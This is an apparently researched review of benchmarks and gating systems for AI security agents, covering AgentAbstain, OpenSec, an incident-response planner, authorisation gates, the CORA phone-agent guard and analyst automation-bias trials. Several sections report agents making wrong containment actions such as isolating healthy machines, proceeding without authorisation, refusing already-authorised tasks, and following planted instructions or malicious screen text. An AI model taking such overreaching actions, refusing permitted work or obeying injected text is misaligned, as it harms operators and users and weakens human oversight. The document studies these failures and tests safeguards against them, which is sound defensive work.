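An agent that abstains implicitly does no direct harm, but it gives nobody a reason to step in. During an attack, a silent stop leaves the intruder free to continue. Kimi K2.5 stopped silently in 37.6% of its should-abstain runs. If silence counted as success, its accuracy on those tasks would rise from 52.1% to 90.6%, the highest of any model. It also had the lowest accuracy on tasks it should complete, so many of these stops may reflect an inability to finish rather than caution.

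### Repeated runs, other software and instructions to be careful

An agent that stops once may not stop the next time. Liu and colleagues ran every task three times with GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.5. On tasks where the agent should abstain, the outcome varied between runs for 16.2% of tasks with GPT-5.5 and 37.3% with Kimi, while overall scores varied by only about three percentage points. An agent with a stable benchmark score can therefore still be unpredictable on a particular task, so an operator can't rely on one successful trial of an isolation scenario.

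The software that runs the model can also affect when an agent abstains. When Liu and colleagues moved Opus 4.7 from Anthropic's own agent software to OpenClaw, a general-purpose alternative, its accuracy rose from 79.0% to 92.2% on should-abstain tasks but fell from 76.1% to 69.5% on should-act tasks. GPT-5.5's accuracy barely changed after a similar move. An operator who changes this software may need to retest when the agent abstains, even if the model stays the same.

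Prompt instructions had a larger effect here than in the question-answering experiments, where telling models to abstain when unsure made almost no difference. Liu and colleagues added a policy that told agents to check for ambiguity, contradictions, missing tools and conflicting results, and to refuse or ask if any check failed. With this policy, Gemini 3 Flash passed 62.9% of pairs, up from 40.1% and above the best score in the main test, but its needless abstentions rose from 5.4% to 11.5% of the tasks it should have completed. DeepSeek V4 Pro improved from 36.9% to 58.2%, but Opus 4.7, which already abstained readily, became too cautious.

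Part of the gain probably comes from the policy's wording. Liu and colleagues wrote the policy knowing all eight reasons to abstain, so it came close to listing what the benchmark would test. A security team could write a similar policy for problems it has met before, such as an approved migration that resembles an attack. That policy would help less with problems nobody has anticipated.

### OpenSec

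Every OpenSec incident follows the same general course, in which an attacker sends a phishing email, uses stolen credentials, moves to another machine, reaches sensitive data and tries to send it out. According to *The OpenSec Incident Response Calibration Index* (2026), GPT-5.2 plays the attacker, within fixed rules. The defending agent has 15 steps, in which it can search logs, read emails and alerts, and try to contain the attack by isolating a machine, blocking a web domain or resetting a user's account. A program compares the containment actions with the incident's true targets and ignores anything the agent only says it would do.

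Barnes extended the test to eight models, with 40 incidents each, in *frontier security agents lack restraint* (2026). The first two columns of figures below come from that paper. The last two are calculated from its results, and calculating the final column required assuming that the published ratio of wrong to correct actions is based on totals across all 40 incidents.

| Model | Incidents in which it acted | Incidents with a wrong containment | Share with a wrong containment when it acted | Wrong share of all containment actions |
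|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 45.0% | 72% | 31% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 52.5% | 45.0% | 86% | 41% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 75.0% | 57.5% | 77% | 31% |
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 97.5% | 60.0% | 62% | 17% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 92.5% | 65.0% | 70% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 82.5% | 82.5% | 31% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 92.5% | 92.5% | 28% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 97.5% | 97.5% | 44% |

All eight models found the real threat whenever they acted. Their errors were extra actions alongside the right ones. GPT-5.2, for example, tended to block harmless billing and personnel domains. It also tended to isolate the machine involved in the attacker's move across the network, which the scoring counts as an error. A real response team might want that machine offline as a precaution, so a few of these errors may be due as much to the answer key as to the model.

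Barnes presents Sonnet 4.5 as the most restrained model because it made a wrong containment in 45% of incidents, compared with 82.5% for GPT-5.2. Sonnet 4.5 avoided errors mainly by acting less often. It took no containment action in 15 of the 40 incidents, and about 31% of each model's containment actions were wrong, so their selective risk was about the same. GPT-5.2 Codex acted in all but one incident and chose its targets much better.

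Even GPT-5.2 Codex's 17% is high. Under the invented costs used earlier, automated isolation during a spreading attack is worthwhile only if the chance of error is below about one in six, and 17% would be roughly at that limit. When the attack is already contained, the limit is 0.2%, and every model is far above that.

The exact percentages deserve some caution. Barnes's January preprint reported wrong containments in 97% of incidents for GPT-5.2 and 72% for Sonnet 4.5, well above the figures in the table. With 40 incidents per model, small differences between models could be due to chance. Barnes also ran the models with default settings, under which Kimi K2.5 reasoned before answering while Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 did not, though an operator would probably turn reasoning on.

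### What it means that missed containment carried no penalty

In each of the 15 incidents in which Sonnet 4.5 never intervened, the attacker reached the stage of sending data out. These incidents don't affect the error rate, which would be 0% for an agent that did nothing in any incident. An operator therefore can't tell from the rate whether an agent is careful or just passive.

OpenSec's combined score has the opposite weakness. A correct containment earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 0.5, a missed one loses nothing, and every step costs 0.1. If p is the chance that a containment is wrong, taking it gains on average

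(1 − p) − 0.5p − 0.1,

which is positive whenever p is below 60%. The penalty for each type of action also stops at 1 point, so after two wrong isolations a third costs only the step. An agent can therefore score well by containing almost everything. In the preprint, GPT-5.2 averaged 3.46 points and the more hesitant Sonnet 4.5 averaged 2.76. Barnes acknowledges the problem and says that the score is not enough to judge whether an agent is ready for use.

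Barnes left out a penalty for missed containment in order to expose excessive action first, and proposes adding one later. An operator would need it from the start, and the right penalty depends on how far the attacker has got. Missing the first stolen password may do little harm if the agent contains the attack two steps later, but isolation can't recover data the attacker has already taken.

Barnes also measures how often an agent consulted trusted evidence about a target before acting on it. GPT-5.2 did so for 37.5% of its containment actions. Sonnet 4.6 had the highest figure, 72.2%, yet made a wrong containment in 92.5% of incidents. Requiring a log search before each isolation would stop some careless actions, but agents evidently also misjudge evidence they have consulted. Each incident contained planted instructions meant to steer the agent, and a model's restraint did not reliably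 predict whether it followed them.

### What the designs measure and what a simulation leaves out

*Agentic Abstention* (Luo, Wen and Wang, 2026), a concurrent study, measures both whether agents stop and how quickly. As Liu and colleagues describe it, the study adapts existing tests of online shopping, command-line work and question answering so that some tasks become impossible. The request may be vague or rest on a false premise, or the item or a prerequisite may be missing from the environment. Liu and colleagues' own results give a partial measure of speed. Agents that succeeded made an average of 0.5 to 2.7 further tool calls after the warning sign appeared, depending on the model. A few extra lookups hardly matter in online shopping, but in OpenSec each one gives the attacker a chance to advance.

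AgentAbstain penalises both needless action and needless refusal, but its sandboxes change only when the agent changes them, so waiting never makes the situation worse. OpenSec has an attacker who keeps moving, but every incident contains a real attack, so the agent never faces a false alarm like the one in the migration scenario, where the right choice is to contain nothing. Luo, Wen and Wang concentrate on tasks that nobody could complete rather than on actions that an agent can easily take but should not, such as isolating a healthy server.

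*SIR-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that investigate security alerts, does include false alarms among its 794 cases, built from 129 patterns of past incidents. The agent it evaluates recognised 97.1% of real threats and rejected 73.4% of false alarms, within the range of 70% to 80% observed for human analysts. These rates would not be good enough for isolating machines automatically. If nine in ten alerts were false and the agent isolated a machine after every alert it accepted as real, about 71% of the isolations would be mistakes. Its verdicts might still be useful to an analyst who checks each one.

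That calculation depends on the share of alarms that are false, which benchmark designers choose but operators don't. Half of AgentAbstain's tasks call for abstention, and all of OpenSec's incidents call for containment, so their error rates can't predict how many servers an agent would wrongly isolate in a month. A simulation also leaves out the customers who lose service, the colleague who could confirm a migration by phone, and the other people changing the same systems while the agent works. It can't show how an agent would respond to warning signs that its designers didn't think to include. Liu and colleagues have not yet measured how well people do on their tasks, so it is hard to say how much of the shortfall comes from the models and how much from ambiguous cases.

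The newest models tested in AgentAbstain were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and the OpenSec results from February 2026 include nothing newer than Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released newer models, but no AgentAbstain results for them seem to be public. Past updates give little basis for predicting how they would perform. Sonnet 4.6 acted in every OpenSec incident and made wrong containments in twice as many incidents as Sonnet 4.5, although a smaller share of its individual actions was wrong.

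## Experiments on systems that enforce a threshold before an action runs

Some experiments, unlike AgentAbstain and OpenSec, put a gate between the model and its tools, then measure how many bad actions it stops and how many sound ones it delays. Of these, the experiment with Hammar and colleagues' incident-response planner is the closest to real security work.

### How the incident-response planner decides

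The original 2025 version of Hammar and colleagues' planner had no way to abstain. A language model proposed several actions, simulated the rest of the recovery after each one, and chose the action with the shortest predicted recovery. This can filter out a hallucinated action if another candidate is sound and the predictions are accurate enough, but if every candidate is hallucinated, the planner still has to pick one. If a model hallucinated half its proposals, each independently of the others, all three candidates in a set of three would be hallucinated 12.5% of the time.

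The 2026 version can reject the whole set. At each stage of an incident, the model reads a description of the system, the security logs and the actions taken so far, and proposes three candidates. For each candidate i it forecasts T<sub>i</sub>, the time that would remain after that action. The planner converts the spread of these forecasts into a consistency score,

λ = exp(−(β/N) × Σ(T<sub>i</sub> − T̄)²),

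where N is the number of candidates, T̄ is the average forecast, and β controls how quickly the score falls as the forecasts diverge. Hammar and colleagues set β to 0.9. Identical forecasts score 1, and widely scattered ones score close to 0.

If the score is above 0.9, the planner takes the candidate with the shortest forecast. Otherwise it gets an assessment of that action from a security expert or a digital twin (a virtual replica of the network) and adds the assessment to the prompt before the model tries again. An operator can interrupt this loop if it has not settled after a few rounds.

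In an example from the paper, an operator faces a possible SQL injection, an attack that slips commands into a database query. The model suggests isolating the database server, blocking the offending address, or updating the firewall rules, and forecasts that 10, 12 and 11 units of time would remain, respectively. The squared differences from the average of 11 are 1, 1 and 0, so the score is exp(−0.9 × 2/3), or about 0.55. Hammar and colleagues present these forecasts as similar and contrast them with forecasts of 5, 60 and 120, which score almost zero. At a threshold of 0.9, the planner would withhold the action in both cases.

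When forecasts are whole numbers, only three identical ones can pass the threshold, because the score is 0.82 if two match and the third differs by one. Every threshold from 0.82 to just below 1 therefore has the same effect.

The score also depends only on the forecasts, not on what the actions are. Three different needless actions pass if the model expects the same result from each. Forecasts of 5, 5 and 4 remaining actions fail, even though the third option may be better. In a denial-of-service attack, for example, one traffic filter can both contain the attack and shut the attacker out. A disagreement of one action counts as much when 40 actions remain as when three do, so the gate is probably strictest early in a long incident, when containment is most urgent.

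### What the planner's test measured

Hammar and colleagues tested the planner on 25 incidents from four published datasets of attack logs, including ransomware, denial-of-service attacks and multi-stage intrusions. The model was a fine-tuned version of DeepSeek-R1 with 14 billion parameters. To set the threshold, they prompted the model with example incidents and checked its actions by hand until they had 100 cases in which the chosen action was hallucinated. Based on the scores in those cases, they chose a threshold of 0.9 to limit the miss rate to 5%.

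The planner needed an average of 12.02 actions to recover from an incident. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the three frontier models in the comparison, needed 16.21. Without abstention, the planner's average probability of hallucination rose from 0.02 to 0.06. The planner asked for feedback 2.24 times on average, and 1.13 of those requests were unnecessary.

Most of the reduction in actions seems to come from parts of the system other than abstention. The 2025 planner, which could not abstain, averaged 13.46 actions against the same 16.21 for Gemini, so it had already achieved about two thirds of the improvement. In that earlier test, Hammar and colleagues found that the average rose to 25.68 without fine-tuning and to 20.87 without the simulated recoveries. The clearest benefit of abstention is the lower rate of hallucinated actions.

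The 2026 paper's guarantee limits the miss rate to 5%, but the paper does not report that rate for the test. If the feedback counts are per incident and 0.02 is the hallucinated share of the actions in the final plans, an average incident would include 0.24 hallucinated actions that passed the gate and 1.11 that it stopped, which gives a rough estimate of 18% for the miss rate. The guarantee covers a single try on cases like those used for calibration, so this estimate would not contradict it, but an operator could not expect the 5% limit to hold for the whole loop. Under the same assumptions, the gate withheld about 16% of proposals, half of them sound.

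### The answer key and the feedback

The four datasets label traffic as harmless or malicious but contain no response plans, so Hammar and colleagues wrote the correct plans, using each attack's timeline, addresses and methods together with standard response procedures. They have published the plans, so others can check them. But an incident often has more than one good response, and one team decided which actions counted as progress.

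This may have favoured their own model. On held-out examples from the 2025 training data, fine-tuning with written-out reasoning raised the share of actions that matched the reference answer from 16% to 89%. The F1 score for choosing the right type of action, such as containment or eviction, rose only from 0.93 to 0.97. Hammar and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning mainly taught the model the style of the training actions. Frontier models without that training might have scored lower because they described or divided up the work differently, even where they understood the incident equally well. The 2025 test also included five false alarms. The 2026 paper does not mention any, so its results may not show whether the planner would leave a healthy server alone.

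The quality of the feedback matters even more. After each abstention in the test, the planner received a written explanation of why the withheld action was effective or ineffective. The frontier models received no such explanations, so the comparison does not separate the benefit of abstaining from the benefit of the feedback.

Hammar and colleagues' mathematical analysis assumes that the feedback is right on average and that the model learns from it as an ideal Bayesian reasoner would. Under these assumptions, the total shortfall over K rounds, compared with always taking the best action, is at most proportional to √(K ln K), so the average shortfall per round shrinks as K grows. If there is also only one best action, the candidates eventually converge on it.

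A digital twin can easily violate the first assumption. If a twin copied the migrated server but not its customers or the calendar of approved changes, it would show that isolation stops the renaming but miss the disruption to the service. This misleading feedback could make the planner more consistent in choosing a wrong action. A human expert might know about the migration, but each request would interrupt the expert and delay the response to the incident. The test did not capture this delay because it measured recovery in actions instead of minutes.

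A later system runs every command in a digital twin before sending it to the real network. In *Agentic Incident Response through Digital Twin-Enhanced Multiscale Planning*, Gao, Li and Hammar (2026) have a planner choose the order in which to restore servers and a language model write the commands. On a network of five servers under three kinds of attack, the system spent 15.1% less time on average carrying out the recovery than frontier models did, and more than 90% of its recoveries succeeded. Testing commands this way can catch a mistake that the model makes consistently, if the twin reproduces the harm.

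### Prompts compared with an external gate

A gate takes work to build, so it should do better than telling the agent to be careful. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian compared the two approaches on seven models as ways to counter what they call compliance bias, the incentive for agents to proceed when they lack the necessary information or authority. They attribute this bias to training, in which human raters tend to prefer confident, completed answers, and to benchmarks and product metrics that reward finished tasks. In one database benchmark, an agent that guesses the right record scores the same as one that checks it first.

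The gate first checks that a tool call contains every required field. A separate GPT-4o model then checks the conversation for the user's explicit authorisation of the action. This model is not given the agent's reasoning, so mistakes in that reasoning are less likely to affect its decision. A third check runs after the action and looks for the expected change in the system. No part of the gate uses the agent's confidence. Its adjustable setting is how explicit the user's authorisation must be for the GPT-4o model to accept it.

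The agents worked in simulated personnel and infrastructure systems, where they could pay bonuses, restart servers and delete databases. In 120 hazardous cases, something was missing or unconfirmed, such as which of two employees named Sarah should receive a bonus. In 24 safe cases, the user had authorised the action. The table shows the share of hazardous cases that were blocked and the share of authorised tasks that the agent completed.

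| Model | Blocked: no policy | Blocked: prompt | Blocked: gate | Completed: no policy | Completed: prompt | Completed: gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3% | 83.3% | 90.0% | 79.2% | 4.2% | 91.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 68.3% | 77.5% | 90.0% | 70.8% | 79.2% | 83.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.8% | 63.3% | 87.5% | 91.7% | 83.3% | 75.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.2% | 75.8% | 90.8% | 25.0% | 4.2% | 75.0% |
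| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.7% | 75.8% | 90.0% | 29.2% | 8.3% | 79.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0% | 81.7% | 90.8% | 45.8% | 62.5% | 91.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 74.2% | 77.5% | 88.3% | 54.2% | 66.7% | 83.3% |

The prompt made every model block more hazardous actions, but its effect on authorised work varied widely between models. GPT-4o completed only one of the 24 authorised tasks, down from 19, because it kept asking for confirmation that the user had already given. Both Claude models also became almost unusable, while GPT-5.4-mini and the Gemini models improved on both measures. The gate made the models behave much more alike, with each completing 18 to 22 authorised tasks and blocking about 90% of hazardous cases. However, Llama completed fewer authorised tasks with the gate (18) than with no policy (22).

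The experiment does not show how much of this was due to the gate itself, because the gate condition also added a sentence to the prompt telling the agent to go ahead without asking again if the user had already confirmed. That instruction addresses the problem that ruined GPT-4o's results under the prompt alone, and nobody tested it without the gate. The prompt in the "no policy" condition told agents to work efficiently and not delay, so that condition was not neutral.

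There are also only 24 safe cases. Even if they were independent, completing 22 of them would be compatible with a true completion rate anywhere from 73% to 99%. They are not independent, because Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian wrote 24 scenarios for the whole study and had a model paraphrase each one five times. The safe cases therefore appear to be four situations, each in six wordings.

At least one of those situations is also questionable. In the published example, the agent offers to pay a named employee $1,000 and the user confirms. The payment tool requires a reason, but neither message gives one. An agent would fail the test if it asked for the reason but could pass if it invented one. This may partly explain why the Claude models completed so few authorised tasks.

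The 90% figure needs similar care because it counts warnings from the third check as blocks, even though they appear only after the action has run. The other 10% was not necessarily harmful, since Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian attribute it to agents that declined by themselves and never called a tool for the gate to check. The scoring also differed, with a program reading the gate's messages in one condition and GPT-4o judging the agents' final replies in the other two. The gap between the prompt and the gate is large enough that some of it is probably real, but the exact rates are weak evidence of how well either works.

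### A calibrated gate for phone agents

CORA, the phone-agent system built by Feng and colleagues, comes closer to using a threshold in the strict sense. A model called the Guardian receives the user's goal and the current screen and produces a risk score, to which CORA applies a calibrated threshold. When the Guardian stops a step, a second model, the Diagnostician, decides whether to abort, ask the user, or have the agent think again. Both models treat the user's original goal as fixed and any text on the screen as untrusted, so they don't accept new instructions from a pop-up.

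Their benchmark, Phone-Harm, has 150 harmful tasks and 150 benign ones. The harmful tasks are divided equally among harmful requests from the user, malicious text on the screen, and mistakes by the agent. The table shows the results on harmful tasks, using the paper's names for the last two measures. AutoGLM is an open phone agent, and both of CORA's models are built on it.

| System | Harmful steps run (of all steps) | "Goal achievement" | "Over-intervention" |
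|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, unguarded | 0.40% | 37.50% | 0.80% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, unguarded | 0.84% | 43.33% | 7.69% |
| UI-TARS-1.5, unguarded | 5.73% | 54.55% | 7.69% |
| AutoGLM, unguarded | 3.58% | 44.44% | 1.58% |
| AutoGLM with a cautious prompt | 4.30% | 45.45% | 3.85% |
| AutoGLM with keyword rules | 24.37% | 47.47% | 46.15% |
| AutoGLM with a model as critic | 4.30% | 46.46% | 3.85% |
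| CORA | 4.37% | 79.80% | 19.23% |

Three of the four unguarded agents ran fewer harmful steps than CORA, but all of them had much lower goal achievement. Feng and colleagues conclude that GPT-5-mini was safe only because it did so little, and that CORA offers a better balance. However, they define goal achievement as the share of steps that the system executed, which is the same as coverage and does not show whether the agent finished the task. In the 50 tasks where the user's request is itself harmful, the agent should stop, so a low score can reflect correct behavior.

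The name "over-intervention" is also misleading, because the measure counts every step sent to the Diagnostician, including those the gate was right to stop. On benign tasks, where every intervention is needless, CORA intervened in 0.42% of steps. That is a good result, although Phone-Harm's benign tasks may be easier to recognise as benign than an approved migration that looks like ransomware.

When Feng and colleagues combined the harmful and benign tasks, CORA scored 89.7% on goal achievement, compared with 77.3% for the best unguarded agent. Those averages imply that the unguarded agents executed all benign steps and CORA executed 99.6% of them, so CORA's whole advantage comes from running more steps on harmful tasks. CORA's combined harm rate was 2.19%, compared with 1.79% for unguarded AutoGLM and 0.20% for GPT-5-mini.

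Some of the published figures are also inconsistent. A second harm measure is supposed to give the harmful share of executed steps, which can never be lower than the harmful share of all steps, but it is lower for GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and the keyword rules. On a separate benchmark, MobileRisk, CORA caught 76% of harmful cases but also flagged 54% of safe ones. Its F1 score, which combines precision with the share of harmful cases caught, was 66%, compared with 19% for the model critic. The two F1 scores are not comparable, because the published rates imply that half the cases were harmful in CORA's test and only about 5% in the critic's.

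The only direct measure of task completion comes from 20 ordinary tasks in the AndroidWorld benchmark. CORA completed eight, AutoGLM without the gate six, and GPT-5-mini 11. The two-task difference between CORA and AutoGLM could easily be due to chance, but there is no sign that the gate reduced task completion. The gate raised the average time per step only slightly, from 20.5 to 21.4 seconds, though steps that required an intervention took 34.1 seconds.

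The design may be weakest in how it handles steps after an abstention. On a set of 1,075 steps with a 5% risk budget, the calibrated threshold let 89.95% of steps run, and harmful steps that ran made up 2.42% of the total. In a separate test of the Diagnostician at the same threshold, 93.30% of steps ran and the harm rate was 5.67%, above the budget. Feng and colleagues do not explain the difference. If the second test includes steps that the Diagnostician released after the gate had stopped them, nearly all of those extra steps were harmful. The conformal guarantee covers only steps that pass the threshold, so a system that later runs some of the others needs a separate limit for them.

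### Which thresholds the experiments covered

An operator choosing a threshold needs to know how results change across a range of thresholds, but most of these experiments test only one or two settings. Hammar and colleagues tested the planner with a threshold of 0.9 and with no abstention. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian describe the trade-off between safety and usability as tunable, but they report only one setting of their gate.

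Feng and colleagues tested the calibrated threshold and five fixed ones. Tightening the threshold from the calibrated value of 0.952 to 0.5 reduced the share of steps that ran from 89.95% to 85.77% and the harm rate from 2.42% to 0.56%, so about 44% of the additional steps that the gate withheld were harmful. By Chow's rule, the stricter threshold is better whenever a harmful step is more than about 2.3 times as bad as an abstention. An unintended bank transfer is surely worse than that, so the best threshold for many users is probably stricter than any in the test. The calibrated threshold had the highest coverage only because conformal risk control selects the loosest threshold that fits the budget.

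Chen, Hu and Wang (2026), in *SAFETY SENTRY*, trace a fuller curve. They trained a small guard model to execute each proposed action, ask a person, or refuse. The guard refuses if that is its most probable decision. Otherwise it compares its probabilities for executing and asking, p<sub>E</sub> and p<sub>A</sub>, and lets the action run only if

p<sub>E</sub> / (p<sub>E</sub> + p<sub>A</sub>) ≥ τ.

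Raising the threshold τ sends more actions to people and leaves refusals unchanged. An operator can therefore adjust the guard without retraining it, and no setting of τ will release an action the guard has refused.

Chen and colleagues measure an over-ask rate, the share of actions that should have run but went to a person, and an under-ask rate, the share that needed a person but ran anyway. They highlight an autonomous setting with an over-ask rate of at most 5%, a conservative setting with an under-ask rate of at most 5%, and a balanced setting that minimizes the sum of the two rates. Given the mix of actions in their test set, the balanced setting weights a wrongly executed action only about 1.1 times as heavily as an unnecessary question. In the earlier server example, a wrong isolation was 500 times as bad as a handover, so that operator would need the conservative setting or something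 stricter.

Every other model tested had a single operating point, with more errors than the guard's curve. DeepSeek-V3 rarely asked unnecessarily (3.7%) but ran more than 57% of the actions that should have gone to a person. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose correctly among the three options about 70% to 73% of the time. The comparison favours the trained guard because it learned from examples labelled under the same rules as the test, while the other models had only a prompt. An operator would also need labelled examples, since what counts as routine differs between organisations.

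Even the best results here have error rates too high for ordinary automated isolation under the costs in the server example. The planner's 2% hallucination rate is about the limit for advisory use when an analyst catches nine in ten errors, and ten times the limit for automated use. At the strictest threshold Feng and colleagues tested, six of the roughly 920 steps that ran (0.65%) were harmful, which is more than three times the automated limit. With so few harmful steps, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 1.3%. None of these experiments had people review the actions the gate allowed, so they can't show whether an analyst would catch enough of the remaining errors.

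## Studies of analysts who work with AI advice

A looser threshold in advisory use makes sense only if analysts reject most of the bad suggestions it lets through. In the running example, an analyst must reject at least 15 of the 20 hallucinated suggestions to match the middle threshold. At the rate measured in the closest experiment on security staff, the analyst would reject about nine.

Analysts show automation bias when they accept an aid's output despite other available evidence that it is wrong, and disuse when they ignore an aid that is right, often because it has raised too many false alarms before. Alert fatigue, the loss of attention from handling many alerts that are mostly false, can lead to either. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes how analysts spend so much time verifying false alarms that they are more likely to overlook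 a real threat.

### What older research on automation found

Psychologists and engineers studied these problems in cockpits and control rooms long before language models existed. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) provides the field's usual framework, which divides a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree. An agent that isolates a server by itself covers all four stages, one that proposes the isolation for approval covers the first three, and an assistant that only summarises the evidence covers the first two.

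The step from the second stage, help with analysis, to the third, help with choosing an action, may matter most. A 2014 meta-analysis ranked the systems in 18 experiments by how much they automated. People with more automation did better while it worked (an average rank correlation of 0.51) but worse when it failed and they had to take over (−0.34). The correlations were stronger, at 0.68 and −0.90, in the experiments that compared these two stages. This suggests that "advisory use" includes two kinds of help that should be distinguished, and that an agent that recommends isolating a server puts its analyst at more risk when it fails than one that lays out the evidence.

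However, the −0.90 appears to rest on only two experiments, and most participants in the 18 experiments were students. A breakdown is also easier to notice than a plausible wrong recommendation. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such results can predict performance in complex workplaces, which they regard as different in kind from simple ones.

A second source of evidence does not help much if people stop looking at it. Aviation Today (2000) describes an experiment in which the psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues tested how people respond to wrong advice from a computer aid. Participants who had only flight instruments missed 3% of the events they were meant to respond to. Those who also had the aid did far worse when it failed to mention an event, and worse still when it gave them false information. Their instruments showed the correct information throughout.

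Wickens and Dixon (2007) reviewed earlier experiments and found that people did worse with an aid than without one when its reliability was below about 70%. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect* gives a similar threshold of about 75% and adds that people may keep depending on an aid below that level even when they would do better to ignore it.

This figure marks only the point at which an aid stops being a hindrance on average. It is a poor target because it doesn't reflect how much harm each error does. In the running example, 97.5% of the suggestions that pass the looser threshold are sound, well above 70%, but each of the 20 bad ones could still take down a server.

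People also often underuse good aids. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, an aid gave people a yes-or-no judgment with an estimate of its certainty. Its sensitivity (a d′ of 3) corresponds to about 93% accuracy if misses and false alarms are equally common. People working with it still performed close to the level predicted by the least efficient models of teamwork that the researchers considered, and they made poorer use of the aid than people in human pairs made of each other. Showing analysts a confidence score therefore does not guarantee that they will give it the right weight.

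People also respond differently to false alarms and misses. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) gave participants aids that were right only 60% of the time. When the aid was prone to false alarms, participants were slower to turn their attention to an alert. When it was prone to misses, they looked away from another task, apparently to watch the system themselves.

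These results fit a distinction between compliance, which is acting when the aid raises an alarm, and reliance, which is relaxing when it stays silent. False alarms tend to reduce both, although ideally compliance would depend only on how often the alarms are right, which for a gated agent is one minus the selective risk. An operator who loosens the abstention threshold may therefore make analysts slower to act even on the agent's good suggestions.

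### A trial with planted errors

The most direct evidence about security staff comes from Microsoft's test of its own product. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025), 167 paid outside security analysts each judged whether 25 real emails reported by Microsoft employees were malicious. One group saw the agent's verdict and a short explanation, and a control group worked without the agent. A third group got the emails in the agent's order, suspicious ones first, without knowing that an agent was involved.

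The agent had judged every email in the sample correctly, so Bono planted two false agent verdicts in each queue: a "malicious" verdict on a harmless email and a "not malicious" verdict on a malicious one, both with plausible explanations. Bono also told the analysts that 80% of the agent's "malicious" verdicts and 95% of its "not malicious" verdicts were right. The table shows how often analysts judged each kind of email correctly.

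| Email | Agent's verdict | Correct, with the agent | Correct, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Malicious | 88% | 82% |
| Harmless | Harmless | 86% | 65% |
| Harmless | Malicious (planted error) | 46% | 52% |
| Malicious | Harmless (planted error) | 54% | 83% |

The last row clearly shows automation bias. Analysts working alone missed 17% of these malicious emails, while those who had read the agent's wrong verdict missed 46%.

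The third row is closer to a needless isolation, because the agent raises a false alarm that the analyst has to overrule. Analysts did so 46% of the time. Each analyst saw only one such email, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 33% to 59%, but even 59% is below the 75% needed in the running example.

Bono concludes that analysts do not rubber-stamp the agent's "malicious" verdicts, since the difference from the control group was only six percentage points and could be due to chance. That is a fair reading, although the sample is small enough that the true difference could be 25 points. The result is less reassuring about analysts as a safeguard. A reviewer who is independent of the agent can still be a poor check on it, and the control group got these emails wrong nearly half the time with no agent involved.

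An analyst can be treated as a second gate. In this trial, the analysts accepted 88% of correct alarms and 54% of false ones, which multiplies the odds that an accepted alarm is correct by about 1.6. The middle threshold in the running example multiplies the odds by 12. If analysts behaved the same way with the 800 suggestions that pass the looser threshold, they would approve about 686 sound actions and 11 hallucinated ones, compared with 540 and 5 under the middle threshold without review. Under the server costs used earlier, rejecting 46% of hallucinated actions would not quite double the limit on the probability of hallucination, while rejecting 90% would multiply it by ten.

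Real errors could be harder to catch than planted ones. The planted errors used emails that the agent had classified correctly, while an agent's own mistakes probably occur mostly in cases that people also find difficult. On the other hand, these analysts could not phone the person who had reported the email, and their pay depended on speed as well as accuracy.

Some of the automation bias may also have been reasonable. If 95% of "not malicious" verdicts are right, an analyst who only slightly doubts the verdict on an email does best to accept it. The same reasoning would apply to an agent that abstains effectively, because a stricter threshold makes bad suggestions rarer and approval without much checking more reasonable. An operator therefore can't assume that the share of bad suggestions analysts catch at one threshold will hold at another.

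The analysts were indeed more productive with the agent, finding 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute, or 3.1 times as many under less favourable assumptions (an agent with 80% precision and recall, and 20% of emails malicious). But both figures depend on the agent closing every email it considers harmless without human review, as the product did at the time. This automatic closing accounts for about 83% of the gain in both cases, so only a small part comes from the agent's advice.

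Under the less favourable assumptions, the agent would close 800 of every 1,000 emails, including 40 malicious ones. At the rates in the table, analysts who read all 800 would catch about 22 of those 40, but they would also flag about 106 harmless ones. Bono argues that little is lost by skipping this review, because analysts who see a "harmless" verdict tend to agree with it anyway. For some organisations, though, the review would be worth the time, depending on how much harm a missed phishing email would do.

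### Other studies of security staff

Other trials report large benefits but provide less evidence about wrong advice. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, compared manual investigation with the use of an AI tool among over 140 participants (*SOC Analyst Fatigue*, 2025). The tool's vendor, Dropzone AI, co-produced the study. Participants with the tool finished 45% faster in one scenario and 61% faster in the other. They correctly decided whether the case needed further action 97% and 85% of the time, compared with 68% and 63% for those working manually. These averages don't separate results by whether the tool was right, so an operator can't use them to calculate how often analysts catch wrong advice.

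Collaboration has a similar benefit in writing tasks. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) cites a study in which 18 analysts worked with model-written summaries of 50 real incidents. Summaries the model wrote alone often left out critical details or contained factual errors. Summaries an analyst wrote with the model's help took less effort and were more readable and consistent. This kind of checking is more thorough than clicking "approve", perhaps because an analyst writing a report has to work through the facts anyway.

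Analysts seem to prefer this kind of help. Singh, Tariq and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs in the SOC*, examined 3,090 queries that 45 analysts sent to a language model over 10 months. The analysts mainly used it to make sense of evidence and gather context, and made the decisions themselves, so their use stopped at the second of the four stages. The queries don't show how often analysts believed a wrong answer.

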